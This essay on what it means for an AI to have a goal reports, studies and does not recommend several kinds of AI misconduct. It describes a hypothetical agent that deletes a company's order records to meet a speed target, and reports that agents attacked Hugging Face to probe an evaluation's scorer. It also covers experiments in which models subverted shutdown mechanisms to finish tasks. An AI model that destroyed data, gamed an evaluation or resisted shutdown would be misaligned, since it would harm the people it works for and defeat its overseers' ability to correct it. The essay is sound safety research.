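A standing desire to help would be good for safety. But a chatbot that wanted approval might behave the same way in most conversations, because users tend to approve of help. The difference would appear when a user was about to make a mistake and did not want to hear about it. An observer who had seen only ordinary requests would have little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

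### Three notions and the harm each predicts

It is therefore useful to separate three things that people may mean when they say that an AI has a goal.

| Notion | How to test for it | Harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues an outcome within one task | block its route while the instructions stay the same | damaging ways of doing what someone asked |
| Its target persists across prompts and contexts | change the instructions and the setting, and see which outcome keeps recurring | the same unwanted outcome in many different tasks |
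| It resists having its target changed | try to change the target, and see whether the system interferes | deception of testers and obstruction of attempts to correct it |

An agent can cause damage by pursuing a target within one task, even if it has no lasting target and no tendency to protect one. Suppose a company tells an agent to make its online shop load in less than a second. The agent compresses the pictures, which isn't enough. It finds that the slowest step is a search through old orders, and when it fails to speed up the search, it deletes the orders. The shop now loads in time, but the company has lost its records. The agent would have left the orders alone if anyone had told it to, and the next day it works on another task and makes no attempt to reduce loading times.

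Christiano's point about prompts is less reassuring in a case like this. A better prompt would have prevented the loss, but someone at the company would have had to think of mentioning the orders. Being able to change an agent's target helps most when people notice a problem before the agent has finished.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Such an aim could arise within a single task, or it could come from a more general concern with scores that the agents had acquired in training. In the second case, it might recur in other tasks.

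A persistent target can make such problems more frequent and harder to fix with a prompt. In CoinRun, for example, an agent with a misgeneralised goal went to the end of one level after another. But an agent with a persistent target won't necessarily resist changes to it. The corridor agent that scores its routes by their signals keeps its update rule when the experimenter clears its memory, so it has the same target in every episode. If she rewrote the rule between episodes, the agent would do nothing to prevent it, because it has no information about its own rule and no move that could protect it.

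One participant in the 2023 discussion said that people, too, have many desires that form and fade without any effort to preserve them, such as a liking for going outdoors every day. The participant compared these desires to a business that makes apple pies as long as they are profitable and closes when they aren't. Someone else objected that the owner probably never cared about pies for their own sake but wanted money or status, and that those desires might be much more durable. If AI systems are similar, a system could give up one target after another without resisting, but still resist changes to the goal those targets served. Tests that change only the immediate task would miss that resistance.

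Most arguments for catastrophic risk depend on the system resisting correction, because people can usually correct a system that lets them. But resistance can be temporary. An agent might interfere with a person who tries to stop it only because it has not finished its assigned task, and it would have no reason to interfere once the task is over.

### Reading too much or too little into a shutdown test

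Researchers have tested for resistance by checking whether language models let someone switch them off. Shutdown differs from a change of target, but a system pursuing an outcome may have a similar reason to avoid both. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown in a simulated working environment, and many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

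In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the same environment in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting shutdown when they stated explicitly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority. A standing desire to survive should not depend so much on that clarification, so the result fits much better with pursuing a goal within one task.

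Critics did not think this made the original behaviour harmless. One doubted that the first instructions had been very ambiguous. A sensible person who is told to take a quiz, and to give up the pen if anybody comes for it, doesn't hide the pen. The critic also pointed out that the model had a reason to avoid shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and that any other goal could provide the same reason. If the goal came from training, a clearer prompt might not remove the resistance. Researchers could test this by giving a model a goal through further training and then creating the conflict without competing instructions.

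This reasoning is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. One participant in the discussion of the result distinguished a narrow form from a general one. In the narrow form, a system avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing a particular task. In the general form, training has made the system inclined to preserve itself whenever it can, even if instructions can override this. The participant thought the narrow form explained everything in the experiment, although the experiment did not rule out the general one. A member of the team that first reported the behaviour largely agreed. The team had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and thought something like a drive to complete tasks was a large part of the explanation.

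A much larger set of experiments supports this reading but also suggests that clear instructions are not a complete remedy. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often they did so varied greatly with the model and with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown. The models were also less likely to obey this instruction in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, since developers generally intend the system prompt to have more authority.

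The behaviour's sensitivity to wording counts against a fixed aim of survival. But it also means that a developer who finds a wording that works can't be sure it will work for another model, or even in another part of the prompt. She would have to anticipate each conflict between finishing a task and obeying a restriction. Even if the behaviour is a misunderstanding, it matters for safety, because an agent that misunderstands its priorities in this way can still do harm.

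The opposite mistake has a long history. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) warns that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, could repeat the errors of attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

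A single transcript in which a model prevents its own shutdown is an anecdote, and it fits both a desire to survive and a desire to finish the task. The shutdown experiments separate these two explanations by changing the instruction, just as moving a target shows whether a system is pursuing the target or its old location. Researchers could also vary how much of the task is left. A model that cares only about finishing should stop resisting shutdown once it has finished, but one that wants to survive should keep resisting.

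### Failures that serve no target

Some harmful behaviour may not be directed at any outcome. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes systematic errors from erratic ones by running a model on the same task many times. When the result is a number, the average squared error has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

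The bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and the variance measures how widely its results are scattered around their average. Suppose two agents are supposed to stop at a marked cell. One always stops three cells to the east. Its squared error is 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. The other stops three cells to the east half the time and three cells to the west the other half. Its average position is correct, so its squared error, also 9, comes entirely from variance and its incoherence is 1. The first agent behaves as if it had the wrong target, while no consistent target would explain the second agent's mistakes.

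In the paper's experiments, errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several experiments, but not all. These results are some evidence that failures in long tasks will often look more like accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong target. Soares's argument is about systems that succeed at long tasks, so the results do not refute it. He would expect an incoherent system to be bad at such tasks.

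An agent that is highly incoherent across runs can also pursue one target steadily within each run. The second agent might settle on the eastern or western cell in its first few moves, then get around every wall on the way there. Repeated runs would show that it had no lasting preference between the two cells, but on any one run it could still damage whatever stood in its path. To test for steady pursuit, an experimenter could add a wall late in each run and see whether the agent returns to the cell it had been approaching or heads for the other one.
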